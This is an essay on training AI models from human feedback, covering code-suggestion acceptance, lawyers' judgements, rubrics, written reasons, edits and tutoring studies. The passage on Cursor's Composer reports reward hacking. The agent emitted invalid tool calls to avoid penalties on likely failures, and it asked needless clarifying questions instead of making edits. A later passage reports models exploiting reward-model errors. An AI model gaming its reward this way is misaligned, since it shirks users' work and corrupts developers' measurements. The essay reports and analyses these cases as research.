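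Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about new code or looking at documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicted acceptances from 61.9 to 83.6 per cent. Without them, a rejection made while searching documentation looks like a judgement of the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted more in the past, or if it came after a longer gap. A model can therefore get more suggestions accepted by targeting receptive people and moments, without suggesting better code.

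Rewarding acceptance can favour less useful code. Suppose a closing bracket saves a programmer one second when she accepts it, and a complete function saves her a minute. She accepts the bracket 90 per cent of the time and the function 30 per cent. Under the simplified reward, the bracket gets an average reward of 0.65 and the function 0.05, although the function saves her 18 seconds on average and the bracket less than one. Mozannar and colleagues warn that choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance can put fragments ahead of complete pieces of code.

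GitHub had this problem with Copilot. According to *The road to better completions* (2025), the company first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, then recognised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began also to count the accepted characters that programmers keep in their code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning erred the opposite way by padding its code with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary ones, much as Meta had penalised long advertisements.

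### A coding agent that learns from its users

Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the company turned users' responses into rewards and could release a new version every five hours, after checking it on a set of standard tests. They said Cursor used real people because programmers, unlike computers, are not easy to simulate.

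In comparisons on live users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent and waiting times fell by 10.3 per cent. The post gives no margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller changes are. All three measures improved, though, and later in 2026 Cursor still described using real interactions as rewards for Composer.

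Composer also gained reward in two ways that didn't help anyone. One involved invalid tool calls, which are incorrectly formed requests to run a command or read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

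The other behaviour was harder to recognise as a fault, because a good clarifying question saves work when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so code it didn't write could not be penalised, and the agent began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. The reward made asking worthwhile whenever an edit was likely to fail, even if the request was clear. The Tab model's zero reward for silence was meant to prevent bad suggestions, but a similar option here let the agent avoid its work. Cursor noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward.

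Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get something done complain when the agent fails. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet, because users notice broken calls and pointless questions within minutes, whereas a security flaw in code that runs correctly may draw no complaints for a year.

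The company has tried to track what happens after users accept code. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's changes still in the user's code after fixed intervals. A language model also reads users' replies for signs that they are satisfied, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfied, such as pasting in an error message. The post describes using both measures to compare versions of the software around the model.

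Survival is better evidence than acceptance, since the programmer has had time to run the code, but it still depends on how carefully she checks it. A programmer who trusts the agent and never reads its edits will keep nearly all of them, including the flawed ones. Another may delete good code because her employer has cancelled the feature. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, feedback will become rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could preserve local knowledge that training on all users at once would average away.

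### Predicting a click without knowing the reason

A model can predict clicks fairly well with no representation of why people click. One of Jung and An's simplest baselines gave a numerical weight to each word and pair of neighbouring words, then added up the weights. It picked the more-clicked headline 69.4 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than Opus 5.5, which must have learned a great deal about human curiosity from its training documents. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters, once trained on clicks, beat all the leading models that the researchers had asked to choose without training them on clicks. The eight-billion-parameter model was right 86.5 per cent of the time, but that accuracy doesn't show whether it relied partly on a representation of readers' interests or only on subtler patterns in the wording.

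Predicting which code suggestions will be accepted probably requires knowing more about the user than predicting advertisement clicks does. If a programmer renames a function, the useful next edit is to update the calls to it. A model that represents what she is trying to do will predict this edit more reliably than one that has only learned which completions people accept. Jain presumes that the Tab model represents the probability of acceptance, or at least whether it exceeds the threshold, but Cursor leaves this to the training process. A model could also represent the programmer's next step well without representing what her program is for.

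Changing the purpose of the output would be more informative than measuring more clicks or acceptances. Suppose a rare-book dealer pays for every click and sells nothing for less than $500. An ad that serves her would state the price at once, so that most readers don't click. AdLlama learned from pairs in which the text with more clicks was always preferred, so it was trained to write the opposite kind of ad. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether it would adapt if the advertiser explained her situation.

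The corresponding case for the Tab model is a student practising loops, who needs to type them herself to learn. When the model offers a finished loop, she may well press Tab, and the reward counts that as a success. A model that served her purpose would suggest nothing, even when she would almost certainly accept a suggestion.

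## Lawyers' comparisons, scoring sheets, written reasons and edits

A lawyer reviewing a contract clause can choose between two drafts, score one against a list of criteria, explain what is wrong with it, or rewrite it. This can give the model's developer more information than a programmer's decision to accept or reject a code suggestion, which provides very little.

Suppose a company has issued warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price, and pays an agent to administer them. Their contract makes the company cover the agent's losses, and the company's lawyer wants to narrow this duty. Draft A excludes losses that a court finally determines to have resulted from the agent's gross negligence. Draft B excludes losses from gross negligence without requiring a court to determine the cause. The wording differs only slightly, but the lawyer has handled such disputes and knows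 that most of them settle. No court then determines anything, so under draft A the company would still have to cover losses caused by the agent's gross negligence.

### Fifty-one lawyers judge 30 tasks

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether lawyers judge model-written answers better by choosing between them or by scoring them. The team came from Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms. They recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge answers to 30 tasks. One task was to revise an indemnification clause in a warrant agreement in the client's favour.

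Each lawyer judged a given task by either comparisons or a rubric, not both. For comparisons, she saw three answers two at a time and picked the better one in each pair. For rubrics, she scored each answer against criteria that other legal experts had written for that task. Answers gained points for content, structure and style, and lost points for faults such as invented material. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

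The researchers needed a standard of quality that didn't favour either method, so they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). Each answer's level applied to six qualities at once, including completeness, precision and the handling of ambiguity. A method did well if the lawyers' judgements matched the intended order.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
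|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements of each task to rank the three levels, then averaged the results over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the pooled order is correct, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and -1 if the order is reversed. The win rate uses individual judgements and counts a tie between two rubric scores as half a win.

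The two figures for comparisons are far apart because pooling removes individual errors. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently picks the higher-level answer 67 per cent of the time, a majority of the 17 will pick it about 93 per cent of the time. Pooling can't improve rubric scores in the same way if the rubric gives both answers the same points.

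When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Drafts A and B, for example, would tie on "excludes losses caused by the agent's gross negligence", because both exclude them. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria did concern one of the six qualities, but most of those 67 concerned completeness, which left little room for precision or ambiguity. Yang and colleagues accept that better rubrics might have narrowed the gap.

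### An order created by a prompt

Claude wrote all the answers, and only its instructions about quality differed. The study therefore shows which method better distinguishes Claude's attempts at excellent answers from its attempts at intermediate ones, but not which better predicts whether an answer would serve a client or persuade a court. Yang and colleagues considered judging quality by case results, but a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side. They relied instead on a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, who thought the differences between the answers resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

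The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the pairs. To test how much length mattered, the researchers had Claude rewrite the lower-level answer in some pairs so that it was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers then repeated 300 of their comparisons, and the share in which they chose the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

Suppose being longer raises the excellent answer's win rate by L, being shorter lowers it by the same amount, and all other differences together raise it by Q. Then

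0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q - L = 0.437

so L is 13.3 percentage points and Q is 7.0. On this simple model, about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for excellent answers went with length. They may have had good reason, because a longer answer can cover more of the law, and rewriting may have improved the lower-level answers in other ways. A reward model trained on the original comparisons could not tell these explanations apart. It would probably learn to score long answers highly, including when a client needs six words removed from a clause.

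Lawyers with four to seven years in practice had a win rate of 0.743 in comparisons, while those with 20 years or more had a win rate of 0.557. Only seven lawyers were in the senior group, so the difference may be chance. But if the intended order closely matched what works in practice, the most experienced lawyers should have recovered it at least as well as their juniors. They may have been looking for something that the prompt didn't vary. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, had a win rate of 0.890, well above the lawyers' average, perhaps because it could recognise the style that such a prompt produces.

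Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either the comparisons or the rubric scores. They published the data partly so that others could train a separate reward model on each and test both on new tasks.

### Training on rubrics

A partner in a law firm can read a rubric, object to one criterion and have it changed, which she cannot do with 1,530 separate choices. She can also trace a low score to the criterion that caused it. Once an expert has written the criteria for a task, a judge model can apply them to any number of new answers. A reward model can also score any number of new answers, but nobody can read its criteria. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, they are attractive for training mainly because they extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers no program can check.

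Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this on medical and scientific questions. Each prompt had its own rubric, and a judge model decided which criteria an answer met. One version of the method calculated the reward as

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a named pitfall 0.9. Suppose the rubric for the company's clause has three criteria: excluding losses from gross negligence (essential), capping the company's payments (important) and using the contract's defined terms (optional). Both drafts meet the first and last criteria but lack a cap, so each scores 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. The lawyer has to know about settlements to think of adding a pitfall for an exclusion that depends on a court's finding. If she adds it, draft A falls to 0.45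 and draft B rises to 0.76.

In a second version, which did best overall, the judge model read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used this version in their main test of where rubrics should come from. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

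| What the model was trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The model trained with the physicians' rubrics scored only 2.8 points higher than the one trained with the unaided rubrics. A language model that could read a reference answer wrote rubrics at least as useful as the physicians'. In this test, a good written answer contained most of what the physicians' criteria added, and a producer could have supplied it.

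Yang and colleagues doubt that this will hold in law, because medicine and science have unusually clear reference answers. A reference answer for the company's clause, for example, might well contain the wording of draft B, but that wording doesn't show that its author left out the court on purpose. A model writing a rubric from the answer would easily miss that the omission was deliberate.

The low score for imitation seems to support learning from judges over learning from producers, but the training methods also differed, as they did in Meta's trial of advertising texts. The test also used physicians' rubrics for marking, which favours models trained on rubrics. On multiple-choice science questions, which are a fairer test, training on rubrics raised accuracy by up to 7 per cent relative to training on a judge's overall ratings. Gunjal and colleagues did not train on people's comparisons,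 so their results don't contradict those from JudgmentBench.

Both studies suggest that adding up points works less well than forming an overall view. The lawyers had to add up points, while Gunjal's more successful judge read the criteria and then assessed the answer as a whole. In a separate test, the researchers altered answers that medical practitioners had approved and asked judge models to rate the original and the altered version. Judges of every size preferred the original more often when they could read the rubric. Yang and colleagues propose that people also use the rubric as a guide to choosing between answers instead of as a scoring sheet.

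Rubrics also change the form in which an expert's knowledge reaches the model. Gunjal and colleagues want a judge to be able to check each criterion without outside context or specialist knowledge. Before training begins, the lawyer therefore has to turn what she knows about settlements into features of the text, which training then rewards. This explicitly teaches the model approved features. It might learn more than that if the rubrics varied with how the output will be used. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written for each prompt worked better than one generic rubric for all prompts, so the link between a request and its criteria clearly matters.

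### A rubric built from experts' explanations

Experts who find it hard to list criteria in advance can often explain a judgement they have just made. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard built a rubric from such explanations in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Their model rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 of these queries by whether the documents each one retrieved answered the question, and explained each grade.

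Four themes recurred in the explanations, including whether the query kept the names and dates in the question. The researchers turned these into criteria for a judge model, checked the judge against grades it had not seen, and combined its score with an automatic measure of the documents found. A small model trained on this reward found up to 6 per cent more of the relevant passages in its top three results than one trained only on whether a search had succeeded.

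Much of the gain probably came from finer grades. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several attempts at one prompt and makes the above-average ones more probable. If all the attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. For a question on which one attempt in ten succeeds, there is a 43 per cent chance (0.9 to the eighth power) that all eight attempts in a group fail. A graded reward can still separate a near miss from a hopeless query. In the experiment, rewards varied within 44 per cent of groups under graded scoring, compared with 6.5 per cent under pass-or-fail scoring.

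The automatic measure was also graded, so the result doesn't isolate what the experts contributed. The test questions came from a general-knowledge dataset, so the experts' understanding of finance had little chance to matter. Still, the experiment illustrates how a developer can turn only a hundred explained judgements into a reward that it can apply to every attempt in training.

### Reasons from a stand-in expert

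Condensing explanations into four criteria discards most of their detail. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) compared this approach with training a reward model on the explanations themselves. They also collected new explanations during training to keep the reward model reliable as the outputs changed.

In one task, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote short stories. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, acted as the expert and gave each story a written assessment and a score out of 100. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average score by 39 points, but required on the order of 100,000 judgements, one for every story. Ye and Benton measured what share of this gain they could recover with fewer judgements.

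A reward model trained to write out the expert's whole assessment recovered all of the gain with a third of the judgements, and about 80 per cent of it, or 31 points, with only a twentieth. In a second task, planning AI safety experiments, the same approach recovered the full gain with a tenth of the judgements. Putting a rubric based on the assessments in the reward model's prompt took fewer resources but recovered only about 35 per cent of the gain in each task. For the planning task, this was no better than giving the reward model the expert's original instructions.

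The researchers also trained a reward model on the scores alone, using as many judgements as in their most successful run on stories. After each update, the writing model took fewer than 200 training steps to start exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and the expert's ratings fell. But a reward model trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both, so the scores apparently added no information that wasn't already in the comments.

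The score-only model produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, so some of their advantage may come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the extra information in their training data. Ye and Benton also compared comments with numerical scores, not with choices between two outputs, so their results don't measure the gain over preference labels. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a critic's judgement from written comments. It doesn't show that knowledge of use can be passed on this way, because the critic was a model that had only the text of each story.

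### Reasons from human raters

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, measured the gain from using raters' written reasons over using labels alone. They trained judge models on a public dataset in which people had chosen between two replies and written a sentence or two explaining why. The ordinary method rewards the judge when its verdict matches the person's choice and does not use the explanation.

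Their alternative uses one model in two roles. The student reads the two replies and writes an assessment. The teacher can also read the person's explanation. At each word of the assessment, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's. In one example, a rater had called an explanation of a legal term "difficult to read". At the point where the assessment names a criterion, the teacher put almost all its probability on "Readability", while the student's was spread over several criteria. The finished judge has no explanation to read, so it must learn to tell from the replies alone when readability is likely to be decisive.

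The explanations had the most effect where the judge chose its criteria. In a sample of assessments, the words that named a criterion made up 0.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 11.1 per cent of the total difference between student and teacher. Hong and colleagues suspected the student might merely memorise the rater's favourite terms, so they excluded from training the 70 per cent of positions where the explanation had most narrowed the teacher's choice of words.

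These are the results for the larger of their two models, which has 30 billion parameters, on pairs of replies from two public benchmarks:

| Test | Trained on choices only | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 71.8% | 79.2% |
| Staying on topic | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics, second benchmark | 87.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety, second benchmark | 92.4% | 88.4% |
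| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 82.5% |

The overall gain was 2.2 points for this model and 2.9 for a smaller one. It was much larger where the hard part is deciding which criteria matter, reaching 9 points on chat for the smaller model. Explanations helped little or did harm where the criterion is obvious, as in mathematics. Without the selection of positions, the larger model averaged 80.2 per cent, no better than with training on choices alone.

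Hong and colleagues had each judge pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing through a series of paired contests. A separate model then compared the winners with reference texts. It chose the winner over the reference text 63.2 per cent of the time when the judge had been trained on explanations, and 55.6 per cent of the time when the judge had been trained on choices. That is encouraging, but they did not use the judges to train another model, and training would select for a judge's mistakes much more strongly than picking the best of eight does.

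In their explanations, the raters mostly mentioned qualities of a reply, such as being correct or hard to read. A lawyer's explanation could also include facts about what happens to a clause after she signs off on it. None of these experiments tested whether training passes on such facts.

### Learning from what people change

Explaining a judgement takes extra effort, but a lawyer who means to use a draft will correct it anyway. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a method that tries to infer the reasons for a user's edits. After each edit, CIPHER prompts a language model for a preference that would explain it, and stores the answer with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their stored preferences and adds the result to the model's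 prompt. The model itself doesn't change, so this is not preference training in the usual sense. The user can read the inferred preference and correct it.

The tests covered 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on the kind of document, which the writing model had to work out. For example, the user preferred brief bullet points for encyclopedia articles and playful storytelling for news. Gao and colleagues counted the tokens that the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

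| Method | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference, given in advance | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. Inferring a single preference for all documents gave worse summaries than learning nothing, much as averaging over private and city tenants harmed the law centre's answers. But CIPHER still did much worse than a system given the true preferences. For summaries, the preference it inferred was closest to the right one of the five only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

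Each set of preferences had an intended use. The playful news summaries were for introducing politics to children, and the bullet points were for taking notes. But the simulated user received only the list of stylistic preferences and edited to satisfy it, so CIPHER's descriptions read like style guides. After 115 rounds, its description of the preferred news summaries mentioned childlike storytelling and playful language, but not children as readers. One description included bullet points and subheadings "for easy scanning", which comes close to the intended use but can only have been the model's guess.

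People played a smaller part in the study. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries. In 73.3 per cent of the pairs, most of them preferred CIPHER's summary to one from a method that put past edits straight into the prompt. Three other people edited summaries, but to fit preferences the researchers had given them rather than for a purpose of their own.

Gao and colleagues did not train on edits and left that for future work. GitHub and Cursor have since adopted simpler measures, which record how much of the suggested code people kept but not what they replaced the rest with.

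An edit also provides a comparison without a separate rating, because the person presumably prefers her version to the original. The two versions differ only where she made changes. As with Meta's pairs of advertisements, the reward model's training data therefore contains fewer differences that could explain the preference than it would with two independent drafts.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, though. To correct draft A, the lawyer deletes the six words "a court finally determines to have". If she also rearranges the headings and moves 200 words, a model trained to minimise edits will learn far more about headings than about the deletion. It may also learn to write clauses whose faults she overlooks, since she edits only the faults she notices.

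### Four judgements of one clause

Suppose the lawyer gives all four kinds of feedback on draft A.

| Signal | What she provides | What a model can learn directly | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | She chooses draft B | B is better here | Which difference mattered, and how much |
| Rubric | A fails the criterion that the exclusion must not depend on a court's finding | The fault and its weight | Why it is a fault |
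| Reason | "These disputes settle, so no court will decide and my client will pay" | How the clause would fail in use | What wording would be acceptable |
| Edit | She deletes six words | Where the fault is and how to repair it | Whether she objected to the law, the cost or the style |

Comparing drafts takes a lawyer the least effort, and it is the only kind of feedback she can give without knowing what bothers her, as when an experienced lawyer may sense that a clause is dangerous before she can say why. Comparisons also record her bias toward longer drafts. A rubric is the only kind of feedback that covers clauses she hasn't read, but it catches only faults its author thought of in advance. Checking criteria one by one also may not draw on the judgement she would use in deciding whether to sign, a weakness shared by labels that report features instead of violations.

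Written reasons can also mislead. People often explain a choice with the first respectable reason that comes to mind, so a lawyer who disliked draft A's style might cite settlements afterwards. An edit shows a version she is willing to send to her client. Collecting the edit with a sentence of explanation would therefore make up for much of what each lacks. The raters in Hong's dataset wrote a sentence or two with every choice.

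The signals differ most when the use changes. Next month the same lawyer represents an agent, who wants the company to cover as many losses as possible. She now prefers draft A, because its exclusion will hardly ever apply. A model that learned only from her earlier comparisons, criteria and edits has evidence only for removing the court from the clause. Her written reason contains a fact that holds for both clients, and a model that combined it with the agent's interests could work out that the six words should stay.

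Training on her reason might not lead a model to do this. A judge model trained by Hong's method might learn to mention settlements whenever it sees an indemnity clause and still choose draft B for the agent.

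## Teachers' judgements and pupils' results in training tutors

A lawyer who edits a clause will use it herself and knows what it has to do. In tutoring, the person who uses the output is usually not the one who knows what it has to do. A pupil stuck on a homework question about profit may just want the chatbot to give her the answer. Her teacher set the question so that she would learn to work out profit herself, and knows that a reply can complete the homework without teaching her how. Neither can be sure that a reply has worked until the pupil tries a new question without help.

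Plato's argument that the user knows best doesn't fit pupils well. His flute player can already play, but a pupil who could reliably judge explanations of profit would have little need for them. A pupil does know things her teacher may not, such as whether she followed the explanation and how close she is to giving up. A developer could train a tutor on pupils' ratings, teachers' judgements or later test results, and each might favour a different reply.

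### Teaching behaviour written into the instructions

Google built its tutoring model, LearnLM, around teachers' judgements. Its developers asked schools, companies and government agencies what they wanted from an AI tutor, and concluded that good teaching varies too much with age, subject and culture for a single definition. *LearnLM* (2024) describes how they let the teacher or company that sets up the tutor define good teaching, and trained the model to follow that definition.

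Every conversation in the training data began with a system instruction describing the teaching behaviour in that conversation. An instruction might be to withhold the answer, use a motivating tone, or change topic after three correct answers. The developers found that vague instructions did harm, because a model learns to ignore text that doesn't help it predict the next reply.

The developers collected preference data in the same way. Each conversation had its own instruction, and people labelled the model's replies by how closely the replies followed it. The account of the training describes these people only as raters, while teaching experts carried out the later evaluation. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on these labels worked much better than imitation alone. The developers attribute this to the labels capturing subtle differences in how replies interpret an instruction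 during a long conversation.

The raters therefore judged whether a reply followed the instruction, which is a narrower question than whether it would teach the pupil anything. If the instruction forbids giving answers and the pupil has failed five times, a rater should still prefer another hint to a worked solution, even if she thinks the solution would help more. Whoever wrote the instruction supplies most of the knowledge of what a reply is for. A teacher can therefore change the tutor's behaviour without new training, as with reward models that receive a stated context. On the evening before an exam, she could ask for full solutions followed by a similar problem. But someone has to notice that the pupil's needs have changed and know what instruction to write.

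### Educators as pupils and as reviewers

The 2024 evaluation used 49 scenarios, each with a learning goal and a type of pupil to play. More than 160 teaching experts played the pupils, talking to LearnLM and to a rival model under the same system instructions. More than 220 other experts then read the conversations and preferred LearnLM by an average of 31 per cent over GPT-4o, 11 per cent over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 per cent over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model Google had used to make LearnLM. These percentages come from ratings on a seven-point scale, so they measure the strength of the reviewers' preference, not the share of comparisons LearnLM won.

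The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative, because the added teaching data is what distinguishes the two models. It shows that the training changed the model in ways that teaching experts recognised and liked. But the experts who had played the pupils had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude.

All these models are now out of date. Google had moved LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models by May 2025, when its team published *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*. The evaluation produced a similar split after 189 educators played pupils in 1,333 paired conversations and 206 experts reviewed the conversations.

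| Models compared | Educators playing pupils | Experts reading the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM and GPT-4o (2024) | Preferred LearnLM | Preferred LearnLM |
| LearnLM and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | No substantial preference | Preferred LearnLM |
| LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | No substantial preference | Preferred LearnLM |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o (2025) | Tie on reaching the learning goal | Preferred Gemini |

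One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it a poor tutor. Educators had the same kind of expertise whether they played pupils or reviewed transcripts, so the difference in their preferences probably comes from the role. Someone trying to finish a task notices the effort a tutor demands, while a reader of the transcript sees who did the thinking. Real pupils don't have a teacher's training to restrain them, so their preferences may differ even more from the reviewers', though educators playing lazy pupils may exaggerate the laziness.

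The people playing pupils also noticed real faults. One complained that LearnLM was too reluctant to give answers when the pupil clearly needed them, a fault that a reviewer checking for good teaching practice could easily miss.

Google now offers this style of teaching through Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that asks pupils step-by-step questions. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company announced it was adding the feature to Google Classroom worldwide.

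### Rewarding a correct next answer

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) added an estimate of the pupil's success to the judgement of teaching quality. The estimate comes from a model that reads a mathematics dialogue and predicts whether the pupil's next answer will be correct. Given a tutor's turn that led to a correct answer and another that led to a wrong one, the model assigns the former the higher probability of success about 76 per cent of the time.

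GPT-4o judged teaching quality with a rubric. It checked whether a reply was accurate, moved the pupil forward, identified the mistake, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the pupil, then gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The two judgements combine as

score = λ × probability of a correct next answer + (1 - λ) × rubric score

with the rubric score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight λ was normally 0.5.

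For each point in a dialogue, the researchers scored a reply from a human tutor and replies from three language models. They used every pair of replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1 as a training comparison, which gave about 9,700 comparisons. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then used direct preference optimisation to train it on the comparisons.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Rubric score out of 10 |
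|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama, imitating human tutors | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama, imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama, trained on the comparisons | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The human tutors were crowd workers playing the part, and GPT-3.5 played the pupils, so the tutors' low scores are not evidence about schoolteachers. The same predictor chose the training comparisons and measured the result, so the trained model's gain may partly come from learning to produce what the predictor scores highly.

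One exchange from the study shows what it favours. A pupil has to find Chloe's profit on 50 dozen strawberries, which she buys at $50 a dozen and sells at $30 for half a dozen. The pupil says Chloe makes $60 profit on each dozen, forgetting to subtract the $50 cost.

| Reply | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor: reminds the pupil of the cost and says to try again | 0.33 | 4 |
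| GPT-4o: works out a profit of $5 per half dozen and asks for the total | 0.59 | 10 |
| Trained model: asks what half a dozen cost, which is $50 divided by 2 | 0.84 | 10 |

Dividing the rubric scores by ten gives combined scores of 0.37, 0.80 and 0.92. The last two replies have the same rubric score, so their combined scores differ only because the prediction is higher for the easier question. Scarlatos and colleagues think the main thing the model learned was to set concrete, manageable tasks. A teacher might well approve of this, but the pupil's mistake was to overlook the cost, and a pupil can divide 50 by 2 without understanding why the cost matters.

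The two criteria would conflict over an even easier question. Suppose a fourth reply states that the profit is $10 a dozen and asks for 50 times 10. The pupil would almost certainly answer correctly, say with a probability of 0.95, but the tutor has done all the reasoning, so the rubric score might be 3. With λ at 0.5, this reply scores 0.63, less than GPT-4o's. With λ above about 0.66, it scores higher than GPT-4o's, and training would teach the model to leave the pupil only the arithmetic.

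In the experiments, raising λ generally increased predicted success and lowered the rubric score. But predicted success stopped rising between λ = 0.75 and λ = 1, and giving it a small weight produced better rubric scores than giving it none. The criteria therefore agree to some extent, perhaps because a pupil is unlikely to answer well after a confusing reply.

Two university students also judged 50 points in the dialogues without knowing which tutor had written each reply. On average they ranked the trained model first, both for leading to a correct answer and for teaching quality. But they hardly agreed with each other about which replies would lead to correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.06), or with the predictor (0.08). If people can't tell by reading which reply will work, their approval of a reply is weak evidence that it will. The researchers did not test the tutors with real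 pupils, which they acknowledge is the study's main limitation.

### Tutors who approved every message

A trial in five British secondary schools did measure what real pupils could do afterwards. Google and Eedi, which runs a mathematics learning platform, report it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When they got the first question on a topic wrong, 91 of the pupils received a written hint prepared for that mistake, and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision.

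The 17 tutors were qualified teachers. In supervised chats, they read each message LearnLM drafted, then approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. They approved 76.4 per cent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. They later found five factual errors in the drafts and nothing harmful.

| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
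|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any further question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on the next topic, but the 95 per cent interval runs from -1.4 to 12.4. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6 per cent. That is encouraging for a trial of this size, but LearnLM worked with a teacher, and nobody measured how it would have done alone.

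The table also suggests a weakness in the proxy that Scarlatos and colleagues used. Compared with a written hint, a human tutor raised success on the second attempt by 26 points, but success on the next topic by less than 5. Much of the immediate gain evidently came from help with that particular question, so a developer who trained only on the student's next answer would overestimate how much the tutor had taught.

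The tutors' edits contain information that LearnLM lacked. About 44 per cent of the edits changed the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor described LearnLM asking pupils to explain an answer they had already got right, when they just wanted to move on. Another 20 per cent changed the tone, for example to greet a pupil whom the tutor had helped before. LearnLM's prompt didn't mention earlier sessions, so the tutor's memory of them was hidden context.

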